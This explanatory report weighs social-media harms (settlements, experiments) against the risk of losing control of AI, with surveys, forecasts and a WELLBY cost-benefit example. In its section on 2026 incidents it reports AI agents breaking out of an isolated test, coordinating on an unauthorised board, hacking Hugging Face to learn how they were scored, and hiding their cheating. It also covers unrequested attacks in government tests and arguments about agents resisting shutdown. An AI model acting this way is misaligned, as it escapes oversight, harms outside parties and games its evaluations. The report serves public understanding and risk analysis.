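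A more recent experiment on X did find an effect. For ten days, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move posts that expressed hostility to the other party up or down in people's feeds (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*). Seeing fewer of these posts made people about 2 points warmer to the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more had the opposite effect. The change is small, and nobody knows how long it lasts. But the result suggests that what a feed shows matters more than whether it is ordered by engagement or time.

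### What courts and settlements charged in 2026

Courts assessed these harms as much larger than researchers had. A Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who said that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child. New Mexico won its own case against Meta, costing the company $942 million. Meta can appeal both results.

The largest confirmed sum comes from a settlement that Meta reached with nearly all US states in August, in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland. The states accused Meta of designing Instagram and Facebook to addict children and of hiding the dangers. The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) gives the total as $17 billion for 47 states, while Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states in trial* gives it as up to $18 billion for 48.

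Meta may never pay part of its settlement of up to $18 billion. *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B to settle social media addiction* (Ashalem de Andres and Alacaci, 2026) reports that about $12.7 billion would go to the states, and the other $5.3 billion depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting similar measures and making similar payments. A judge still has to approve the agreement. It ended the trial without a verdict, so there is no finding of liability to appeal, and Meta denies the allegations. Individuals and school districts are still suing.

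Spread over ten years, $12.7 billion is $1.27 billion a year, or about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Florida refused to join, and its attorney general called the payouts "peanuts" compared with the harm. Meta's shares rose about 1% on the day.

Some reports also mention a $25 billion privacy penalty against Meta, which would exceed all the other sums combined. It is much less well confirmed than the settlement, so it is a poor basis for estimating harm.

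None of these figures measures how much harm Meta has done. The Los Angeles award is for one person, and multiplying it by the number of teenagers on Instagram would assume that all of them had suffered as she had. Penalties measure harm even less well, because they often depend on how a court counts violations. Suppose a law sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and a company shows a million users the same misleading notice. The penalty is $5 billion if the court counts every user but $5,000 if it counts the notice once, even though the harm to users is the same.

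A settlement depends on what each side expects to happen in court. If Meta had thought it had a 40% chance of losing $40 billion, it would have saved money on average by settling for anything under $16 billion. The states could have believed the harm was far greater than the settlement and still accepted it, because they might have lost. The states also accused Meta of collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent, which is illegal whether or not a child is harmed.

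The other terms of the settlement may do more good than the money. According to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), users under 18 would have a daily limit of two hours and couldn't use the apps between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifted the restrictions. They could also choose a feed that isn't personalized, and an independent auditor would check Meta's compliance. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap agreed to similar steps, the daily limit would fall to one hour. Shared limits are a sensible response to a product market trap, because a teenager loses less by logging off when her friends have to log off too.

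### Which harms anyone can total

Fraud is the easiest harm to add up. An economist could start with the losses that victims report, raise the figure to include unreported losses, and lower it for frauds that would have happened without the platforms. The result would be a real estimate of gross harm, though uncertain, perhaps by a factor of ten.

She could also estimate the effect on adults' mood by multiplying the average effect by the number of users. That figure would already be net of Facebook's benefits, because people who leave Facebook lose the jokes and family photographs as well as the arguments, and their mood afterwards reflects both. Subtracting the pleasure of using Facebook would count that pleasure twice.

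The experiments leave out some benefits. People who left Facebook in 2020 could still use Messenger and WhatsApp, so they didn't lose their easiest ways of reaching friends. A bakery that finds customers through Instagram benefits even if its owner is no happier for using it. Voters who learn about an election from Facebook may vote more sensibly, which helps other people too.

For teenagers, the economist would have to choose between Haidt's view and Odgers's, or report both. She couldn't give a useful total for political hostility, because the experiments changed individual feeds and the worry is about whole countries. Nor could she give one for the violence in Myanmar, because nobody knows how much Facebook contributed, or for the sexual abuse of children. Police can count the abusers who met children through Instagram, but not how many of them would have found a victim without it.

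Whether to use gross or net harm depends on the remedy. If a regulator makes Meta check who buys investment advertisements, users keep nearly all the benefits of Facebook, so the regulator should compare the cost of the checks with the gross harm from the frauds they would prevent. If a government bans social media for everyone under 16, it also takes away benefits, such as a lonely fifteen-year-old's online friendships, and has to subtract them from the harm the ban would prevent.

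## How likely loss of control is

Published estimates of the chance that AI ends in disaster range from 0% to 100%. The people who give them disagree, but they are also answering different questions. Some mean extinction within ten years, and others mean any permanent loss of human power, whenever it happens. All these figures are called "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom".

### Three numbers in one

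A probability of doom combines three others: the chance that somebody builds AI systems by a given date that are capable of escaping human control, the chance that people lose control of such systems if they exist, and the chance that losing control kills everyone or permanently disempowers them, rather than causing serious harm from which people recover.

Suppose a civil servant thinks there is a 60% chance that capable systems will exist by 2050. If they do, she gives a 20% chance that people lose control of one, and if that happens, a 40% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. Her probability of losing control is 0.6 × 0.2, or 12%, and her probability of doom is 0.12 × 0.4, or about 5%. A colleague who shares her first two estimates but puts the third at 2% gets a probability of doom of about 0.2%. Their probabilities of doom differ by a factor of 20, although both put the chance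 of losing control at 12%.

She has to estimate each number assuming that the earlier steps have happened. If she lowered the 20% because nobody may ever build such a system, she would count the same doubt twice.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a more detailed version of the argument by Joe Carlsmith, who makes six claims about the years to 2070. Carlsmith thinks it will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and that people will have strong incentives to do so. He thinks developers will find it much harder to build aligned agents than misaligned ones that look good enough to deploy, and that some of the misaligned ones will seek power over people. He then claims that this will grow until humanity is completely disempowered, and that this would be an existential catastrophe. Some philosophers reject even the last claim, in some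 cases because they think whatever replaced humanity might be wiser.

### What AI researchers answer

Most of the estimates that newspapers attribute to AI researchers come from a survey that the research group AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. AI Impacts published the latest round in September 2026, during the public alarm over Jacob Coxon's resignation. The researchers had answered in December 2024, so their answers can't reflect anything that happened in 2026.

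According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at six leading venues how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and about 10% replied, leaving 1,580 people after it removed those invited by mistake.

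The doubling of the median is less dramatic than it sounds. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives the 2023 mean as 16.2%, so the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, and a modest change of opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that a quarter of the 2024 answers were 1% or lower and a quarter were 25% or higher. This disagreement makes it harder for an outsider to defer to the experts.

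The question also doesn't match loss of control very well. It includes extinction that people cause deliberately, for instance by designing a virus with the help of an obedient AI system, and leaves out a loss of control from which people eventually recover. The 10% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the chance of losing control.

Some people suspected that worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to doubt that this explains the result. The invitation didn't mention risk, and nearly everyone who started the 2023 survey finished it. Researchers who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as the whole group. This eases the worry about bias, but people who have hardly thought about a question don't usually have much insight into it. AI Impacts itself says there is little reason to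 think the forecasts are highly reliable.

The researchers' dates are a good reason to be cautious about their forecasts. They gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked others in the sample when machines could do every occupation, the date was 2098. A machine that can do every task could presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap suggests that the wording of a question affects the answers at least as much as what the researchers know about AI.

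They also worried more often about two harms that involve platforms. Looking at the next thirty years, 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI that makes false information easier to spread, and 77% in large-scale manipulation of public opinion, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. This is consistent with their answers about extinction, since someone can think a disaster has a 10% chance and still worry more about a harm they consider almost certain.

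"Catastrophe" can mean something much milder. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about harms by 2030. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that they gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, but the definition included losses above $100 billion, which enough online fraud could cause without threatening human existence.

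A chatbot's estimate probably adds no independent evidence to these surveys. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with far less spread than among researchers. Almost a fifth of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models are probably repeating what people have written.

Individual researchers have given higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) compares Evan Hubinger's estimate with two others. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, without giving a timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, but only if governments and companies do nothing to regulate AI or jointly slow it down. These researchers spoke during a public argument about extinction, so they are a poor sample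 of their colleagues. Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's figure not unreasonable but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

Researchers outside the companies are just as divided. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely extinction, or a comparable loss of control over the future, is before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at one Swedish university answered 60% to 80%. Others thought the risk was low, and some said nobody knows enough to give a figure.

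### Why superforecasters are less worried

Superforecasters are people with unusually good records of predicting events such as elections and wars. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 89 of them together with experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the two groups made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds.

The superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, according to The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). The AI experts in the tournament put it at about 3%, according to IDM. The superforecasters also gave a 2.1% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, so they expected most such catastrophes to leave survivors.

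| Who answered | When | Outcome and deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | About 3% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, no deadline | Median 10% |
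| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Extinction within ten years | Above 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving | 2026 | Extinction, no deadline | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams | September 2026 | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

Neither side of the tournament persuaded the other much. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened. Humanity has never died out, and most predictions of its end have been wrong, so they start close to zero. Experts on AI risk start from how the technology works and what could go wrong with it. The superforecasters' method is excellent for questions that resemble many earlier ones, but there is no record of encounters with machines smarter than people. On the other hand, many experts chose to work on AI risk because they already thought it was high.

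Forecasters with good records can also give high estimates. The Irish Times mentions a separate group of nine expert forecasters who gave a 30.5% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told the newspaper that the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, but that such scattered predictions mainly show how little anyone knows.

Both groups in the tournament underestimated AI progress on shorter-term questions. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts did better, though still badly, which is a reason to trust them somewhat more about how fast AI will improve. It is a much weaker reason to trust them about whether people would lose control of a capable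 system, or recover afterwards.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025 the panel's median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. The experts disagreed widely about particulars. A quarter gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

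In June 2026 the institute reported that, assuming artificial general intelligence arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The strict definition required AI to beat nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute also said recent results suggested that experts were still underestimating progress. If superforecasters now expect such AI slightly sooner than experts do, disagreement about timing can't explain why they have been less worried about extinction. They are probably more confident that people will keep control of AI, or that humanity would survive losing it.

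Forecasting records can't show whether 0.38% or 3% is right. Distinguishing such low probabilities would require checking forecasts of hundreds of similar events, and if humans went extinct, nobody would be left to check the forecast.

### What the agents did in 2026

The Hugging Face break-in is much better evidence about current systems than any survey. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from each other. Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* describes how the agents found ways to communicate, then hacked Hugging Face and some of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI didn't notice until Hugging Face told it.

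OpenAI concluded on 20 July, about a week after the attack, that its agents had probably carried it out, and it moved to contain them. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

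In September, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported tests of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's filters against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier and less capable model, did so in 6.3% of runs, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

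Loss of control has three conditions: capability, a harmful tendency and access. The incidents are strong evidence of the tendency, since agents repeatedly acted outside their authorised scope. OpenAI supplied the access by mistake. But the incidents don't show that agents can stop people from regaining control. OpenAI could act against the agents once it knew what was happening, and doing so wasn't extremely difficult.

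The week that passed before OpenAI understood what had happened is more worrying, because people will use an off switch only if they know they need to. A more capable swarm might do far more damage in that time, or copy itself to other computers. The main question left open by the July attack is whether it could.

In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI systems didn't yet have the capabilities for loss of control, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. Models had also become better at telling tests from real use, so tests may not show how they would behave in real use. In September, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). The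 two assessments may differ less than they seem to, because Christiano had seven more months of evidence, including the attack.

An essay in the Breakthrough Journal attributes the attack to how the agents were trained and tested, without supposing that they had a will of their own. Training had rewarded undetected cheating, so the agents learned to cheat and to hide it. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, huge computing budgets and a badly secured test environment. The essay compares such tests to test flights, which push a prototype to extremes to find where it fails. It reports no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards.

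This explanation is plausible but not very comforting, because anyone who fears loss of control already expects training to reward the wrong behavior without developers noticing. The comparison with test flights is also a poor one, because Hugging Face wasn't part of the test.

### Would a capable AI seek power?

Arguments that people would lose control of capable AI usually rely on instrumental convergence. This is the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek it. The standard example is a machine that resists being switched off so it can keep making paperclips.

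Thorstad agrees that power is useful for many goals but argues that little follows from this. Money would help him with his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Most people want some power, but hardly anyone wants it badly enough to disempower all of humanity to get it. The argument for catastrophe has to show that many kinds of AI agent would want power that badly.

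People who defend the argument point to systems that learned the wrong goal. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these systems were very simple, and that language models understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was superintelligent and had the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, then asked if it would give everyone tumors to speed up its research. It said it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons.

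That test shows less than he suggests. A model that can explain why something is wrong may still do it if training has rewarded it for similar things. OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face to learn how a test was scored, could probably have explained why they shouldn't. But the break-in resembled cheating on an exam more than planning a coup, and he is right that no known example comes close to an agent willing to sacrifice humanity.

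There is also a mathematical argument, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Suppose an agent can end up switched off or in one of three other states, and it values these four outcomes at 3, 2, 1 and 0 in some order. Being switched off has the highest value in only 6 of the 24 possible orders, so in the other 18 the agent does better by staying on. Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind, in which options that keep more outcomes available tend to be best for most ways of shuffling the values.

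Thorstad objects that we can learn little about real agents by counting preference orders. He imagines adding "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep and from which it can never leave. By the same counting, most agents would prefer Dreamland, so developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, then the counting isn't a good guide to whether agents would avoid shutdown either.

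Training also doesn't set an agent's values at random. A decent person isn't likely to harm an old lady at a crossing, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her across. Developers try to train agents to have decent values too, and Thorstad thinks even imperfect training could teach an intelligent system that disempowering humanity is worse than being switched off.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the theorem proves that AI will seek power. But it doesn't show how often training will fail, and Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments don't establish their conclusion. A harmful loss of control also doesn't require AI that wants to rule the world. Agents might spread across thousands of computers just to finish a task, and people might need years to remove them. A reader convinced by Thorstad should therefore lower her estimate of permanent disempowerment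 more than her estimate of losing control.

### Steven Pinker and the single number

In 2023, the psychologist Steven Pinker complained that people who fear AI reason by "throwing in one dubious assumption after another" (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, 2023). Long chains of assumptions do deserve suspicion, including the argument that angry social media feeds lead to failed treaties. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) answer a similar objection by saying that AI is already harmful, which doesn't address it. A better answer is that people could lose control in several ways, so a false assumption about one doesn't rule out the others.

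In the autumn of 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined and gave his reasons in an open letter. One is that intelligence isn't a quantity that simply keeps growing. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 and that some later model will be more intelligent than people.

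Alexander's reply is convincing about whether AI will become more capable, but it doesn't deal with the need for experiments. An AI system trying to make a new virus would need a laboratory and time, and somebody might notice. Hacking is different, because an agent can experiment on software without touching the physical world.

Pinker also thinks that doomsday scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, which is close to Thorstad's objection. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, he admits that he underestimated language models and didn't foresee how recklessly companies would release them. Although he rejects the prediction of extinction, he takes cyberattacks, bioterrorism and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and wants independent oversight and human control.

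Pinker returned to the dispute in November 2026 with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He begins with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote, in which a superintelligent system kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. He notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three, and that *AI 2027* had called 2027 the most likely year, then about six weeks away. An uneventful 2027 would be stronger evidence against that timetable than against the danger, especially since the scenario places the killing in 2030.

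Other critics object to giving any number. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay reissued in 2026, argues that such figures "launder vague intuitions and fears through a facade of quantification". Its authors support forecasting in general, and one advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, but they say no tested model or method produces the figures for extinction. AI Impacts replies that governments act on guesses about the future anyway, and that the survey at least disproved the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried. Both are right, and how a government should decide when the probabilities are disputed is a separate question.

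The Breakthrough Journal essay argues for shifting attention from extinction to catastrophes that people would survive. It cites a 2025 study by the research organisation RAND, which ruled out extinction through nuclear war because there aren't enough usable warheads, although hundreds of millions or even billions of people could die. It would be absurd to dismiss such a war because some people would survive, and summarising the risk as a single probability of doom encourages that mistake. But the essay's argument is about whether AI could physically kill everyone. People could also survive but permanently lose any say over their future, which a shortage of warheads wouldn't prevent.

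### What would change people's minds

People who expect a loss of control should worry less if capable agents had many real chances, over months, to exceed their instructions and rarely took them. It would also be reassuring if the UK AI Security Institute repeated its tests on each new model and the 29% fell close to zero, provided the models hadn't merely learned to recognise the test. Another reassuring result would be if one team secretly trained a harmful aim into a model and other teams reliably found it.

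Sceptics should worry more if an agent kept running after its developer had tried to stop it, or gathered money and computers to make itself harder to shut down. An agent that accepted severe harm to many people in exchange for power would be the key evidence against Thorstad's view. The Breakthrough Journal's explanation of the July attack would be much less convincing if released models, with their normal safeguards on, did the same thing while working for ordinary customers.

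Forecasters who think capable systems are decades away should move their dates earlier if agents start to complete long research projects without human help, and those who expect superintelligence by 2030 should move theirs later if agents make little progress on such projects for several years.

The number of reported incidents is a poor guide to how likely loss of control is, because companies that look harder will find more of them. A year with few reports is also weak evidence of safety if that year's agents weren't capable of resisting their developers.

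## Both harms on one scale, with a worked example

A government that wants to compare people's low moods with a small chance of everyone's death needs a unit that can measure both. Economists have four candidates: deaths, healthy life years, WELLBYs and money. Each leaves some harms out, and the choice of unit can favor one side of the comparison.

### What each unit misses

Deaths are the easiest measure to understand. A count of deaths would include suicides to which a platform contributed and whatever share of the killings in Myanmar was due to Facebook. It would leave out fraud and nearly everything researchers measured when they paid people to leave Facebook. For AI, counting deaths works well for extinction, but the count would be zero if everyone survived but permanently lost any say over the future.

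A count of deaths also gives equal weight to the death of a girl of fifteen and that of a man of ninety. Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) correct this by measuring years of healthy life, with a year in full health counting as 1 and a year with an illness counting as less. Suppose health economists score a year of depression at 0.7. If Instagram leaves a student depressed for two years, she loses 0.6 QALYs. But a pensioner who loses his savings to a scam advertisement and stays healthy loses no QALYs. The economists Frijters and Krekel (2022) object that health measures miss joy, status and fulfilment, which people might also lose in a world where AI systems made every decision and kept everyone healthy.

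WELLBYs cover more, because people can take anything into account when they say how satisfied they are with their lives. To include deaths, economists need to know the point on the scale at which living is no better than not living. According to Frijters and Krekel, people put that point at about 2 and the UK Treasury uses 1, while a very healthy person normally scores about 8. A healthy year is therefore worth 6 or 7 WELLBYs. The unit misses harms that people don't notice or have got used to. A woman whose private messages have leaked will be as satisfied as before until she finds out. If citizens gradually lost their influence to AI and still rated their lives at 7, a total in WELLBYs would show no harm.

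Money is the obvious unit for fraud, and the value of a statistical life extends it to deaths. Economists usually derive this value from what people will pay to reduce a small risk, as the politician and economist Andrew Leigh explains in a lecture on human extinction, the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026). If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death, which is the figure the US Department of Transportation uses for 2025. For unhappiness, HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper* explains that the lower end fits the value the government already puts on a healthy life year, and the upper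 end comes from research on what people would pay to be more satisfied.

Richer people can pay more to avoid a risk, so a death in Myanmar may count for much less in money than a death in Michigan. The economist Chevalier (2025) notes in *Existential AI risk* that even European estimates of the value of a life are only about half as large as American ones. Economists also disagree about how to value children's lives. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed using twice the adult value, and the economist Kip Viscusi replied that there was "no sound rationale" for its approach, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). For AI, nobody has a price for permanent disempowerment, and a price based on small risks to individuals may not apply to the death of everyone.

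### Working through the example

WELLBYs are probably the best of the four for this comparison, because researchers studying platforms have mostly measured unhappiness. The example below counts only people alive today. All its inputs are assumptions, chosen partly to keep the arithmetic simple.

Assume that 3 billion people use platforms and that this lowers each person's life satisfaction by 0.1 points for ten years. This effect is close to what the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram would imply if changes in mood were treated as changes in life satisfaction.

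3 billion people × 0.1 points × 10 years = 3 billion WELLBYs

For AI, assume a 1% chance that people lose control during the same decade and that everyone dies as a result. Assume also that the 8 billion people alive would otherwise have lived another 40 years on average, with each year worth 5 points. Each death would then mean a loss of 200 WELLBYs.

1% × 8 billion people × 200 WELLBYs = 16 billion WELLBYs

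On these assumptions, the expected loss from AI is more than five times the loss from platforms. The break-even probability is the platform loss divided by 1,600 billion WELLBYs, the loss if the catastrophe were certain.

3 billion ÷ 1,600 billion = about 0.19%

That is roughly 1 chance in 530 per decade. HM Treasury recommends a similar calculation, which it calls switching point analysis, when officials can't put a value on some effect of a policy. The officials ask how large the effect would have to be to change their decision.

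If the risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100, the forecasts from the 2022 tournament fall on opposite sides of 0.19% a decade. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 works out to about 0.05% a decade, and the experts' 3% to about 0.4%. The even spread is a guess, though, and anyone who expects superhuman AI within a few years should put much more of the risk in the coming decade.

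The example also assumes that losing control always kills everyone. If it did so only 40% of the time, and otherwise caused no lasting damage, the break-even probability of losing control would rise to about 0.47%.

### Changing the inputs

Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs of a calculation to see how much the answer changes. The table does this for the example.

| Change to the example | Loss from platforms, billion WELLBYs | Expected loss from AI, billion WELLBYs | Break-even probability |
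|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 16 | 0.19% |
| Platforms have no effect on life satisfaction | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| The chance of losing control is 0.1% | 3 | 1.6 | 0.19% |
| The chance of losing control is 10% | 3 | 160 | 0.19% |
| Losing control kills a tenth of people, with a 1% chance | 3 | 1.6 | 1.9% |
| Losing control kills a tenth of people, with a 10% chance | 3 | 16 | 1.9% |

Platforms are the larger harm if the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, or if it is 1% and nine in ten people survive. Both changes are well within the range of what informed people believe, so the example can't show which harm is larger. A reader can still use it to see which of her beliefs determines the answer. For example, someone who thinks platforms have no net effect on their users will always find AI worse, however improbable the catastrophe.

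The break-even probability depends much less on the value of a year of life. It falls only to about 0.16% or 0.13% if a healthy year is worth 6 or 7 WELLBYs, the values Frijters and Krekel give, instead of 5.

The two harms would be closer in size if disempowerment caused no deaths. Suppose everybody survived a loss of control but was one point less satisfied for the remaining 40 years. A 1% chance of that would be an expected loss of 3.2 billion WELLBYs, almost the same as the loss from the platforms.

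The result also depends on whether all the monetary values come from the same source. At the UK Treasury's 2019 rate, a death that costs 200 WELLBYs is worth £2.6 million, or about $3.4 million at $1.30 to the pound. The US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life for that year was $10.9 million. Using the British figure for unhappiness and the American one for deaths would therefore give deaths about three times as much weight as they have in the example, and lower the break-even probability to about 0.06%.

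### What another billion dollars would do

A funder needs to know how much of each harm more money would prevent. Suppose $1 billion would remove 1% of the platform harm over the decade, perhaps by paying for regulators who force changes to feeds. That would save 30 million WELLBYs. Suppose the same sum spent on making AI safer would remove only 0.1% of the risk, because researchers are much less sure what works. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 1% to 0.999%, saving 16 million WELLBYs in expectation.

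The order has reversed. AI is still the larger problem by a factor of five, but spending the billion dollars on platforms would do almost twice as much good, at about $33 per WELLBY compared with about $63 for AI.

A small change in the assumptions would reverse the order again. If the AI work removed 0.2% of the risk instead of 0.1%, it would save 32 million WELLBYs and come out slightly ahead. Nobody could measure the difference between those two percentages. No one has shown that a billion dollars would remove 1% of the harm from platforms either, though researchers could at least test the effect of a particular change to a feed.

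Both costs are also suspiciously low. The British government values a WELLBY at £13,000, which is hundreds of times more than $33 or $63. Governments may be missing two very good opportunities, or the assumed effects may be far too optimistic. If the assumed effects are roughly right, a government should pay for both projects, and the ranking matters only to a funder who can't afford both.

### Where the example stretches the evidence

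The weakest input is the 0.1 points that each user loses every year. The example treats a change in mood after five extra weeks off Facebook as a loss of life satisfaction that continues for ten years.

HM Treasury tells analysts to scale down any effect that lasts less than a year, so a six-month effect counts half as much as a year-long one. By that rule, an improvement of 0.12 points over five weeks is worth about 0.012 WELLBYs. In the example, each user loses one WELLBY to platforms over the decade, more than 80 times as much. If users got used to the harm after one year, the total loss would be 0.3 billion WELLBYs instead of 3 billion, and the break-even probability would fall to about 0.02%.

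Mood also differs from life satisfaction. A man may feel less anxious for a few weeks after leaving Facebook and still rate his life satisfaction at 7 out of 10. The Treasury has no standard method for converting changes in mood into money. It is also less confident in estimates of how small changes affect life satisfaction than in estimates for large ones, such as losing a job.

The 0.1 figure could also be too low if users are in a product market trap and would gain much more by leaving together than by leaving alone. No one knows whether the effect is similar for a fourteen-year-old or for a shopkeeper in Lagos.

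Some of the worst platform harms hardly affect the total. Even if Americans lose $19 billion a year to frauds that begin on social media, the loss over a decade is about 11 million WELLBYs at $17,000 each, less than half of one percent of the platform harm in the example. The 10,000 deaths in Myanmar would add 2 million, even if Facebook had caused all of them. These figures leave out the shame of fraud victims and the suffering of the Rohingya who fled, but including them would probably not change the total much. Almost all of the total comes from a change in mood so slight that researchers needed thousands of participants to detect it.

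This happens because WELLBYs add up tiny losses across billions of people. In the example, 2,000 people who are each 0.1 points less satisfied for a year count as much as one death. Readers who find this absurd will also have to reject the 3 billion total. The method also assumes that a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale, so moving one person from 3 to 4 does as much good as moving another from 7 to 8.

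The platform figure also subtracts the pleasure people get from Facebook, while the AI figure ignores AI's possible benefits. Leaving them out is reasonable for a foundation deciding whether to fund safety tests, which take few of those benefits away, but a government considering a ban on advanced AI has to count what people would lose.

Economists get very different answers when they calculate how much extinction risk from AI people should accept. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner calculate that a planner who cares about everyone's welfare should accept a one-off risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28%. In his slides, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) considers AI that would make the economy grow by 10% a year. He finds that people should accept a 33% risk of extinction if they go on valuing extra consumption highly as they get richer, but 2% or less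 if they soon have all they want. If AI also halved death rates, even the second group should accept about 25%, because a death from cancer counts the same as a death caused by AI.

### A cost-benefit test for governments

The two best-known calculations of what governments should spend to prevent an AI catastrophe don't include platforms. Both leave out future generations, at least at first, and compare the cost of the spending with its benefit to people today.

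Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the rules that US agencies use for road safety and pollution. They consider catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, whether through nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI. Their formula for the benefit to Americans is:

Benefit = cut in risk × 5/9 × US population × value of a statistical life ÷ 1.07¹⁰

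The 5/9 is an American's minimum chance of dying in such a catastrophe, since it kills at least 5 billion of a world population below 9 billion. The last term discounts the benefit by 7% a year for ten years, cautiously assuming that the government pays now and the protection comes only at the end of the decade.

The worked example assumes that a package of measures would cut the risk over the decade by 0.1 percentage points. With 330 million Americans, this would save about 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation used for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting. The measures would cost less than $400 billion, so their expected benefits exceed their costs.

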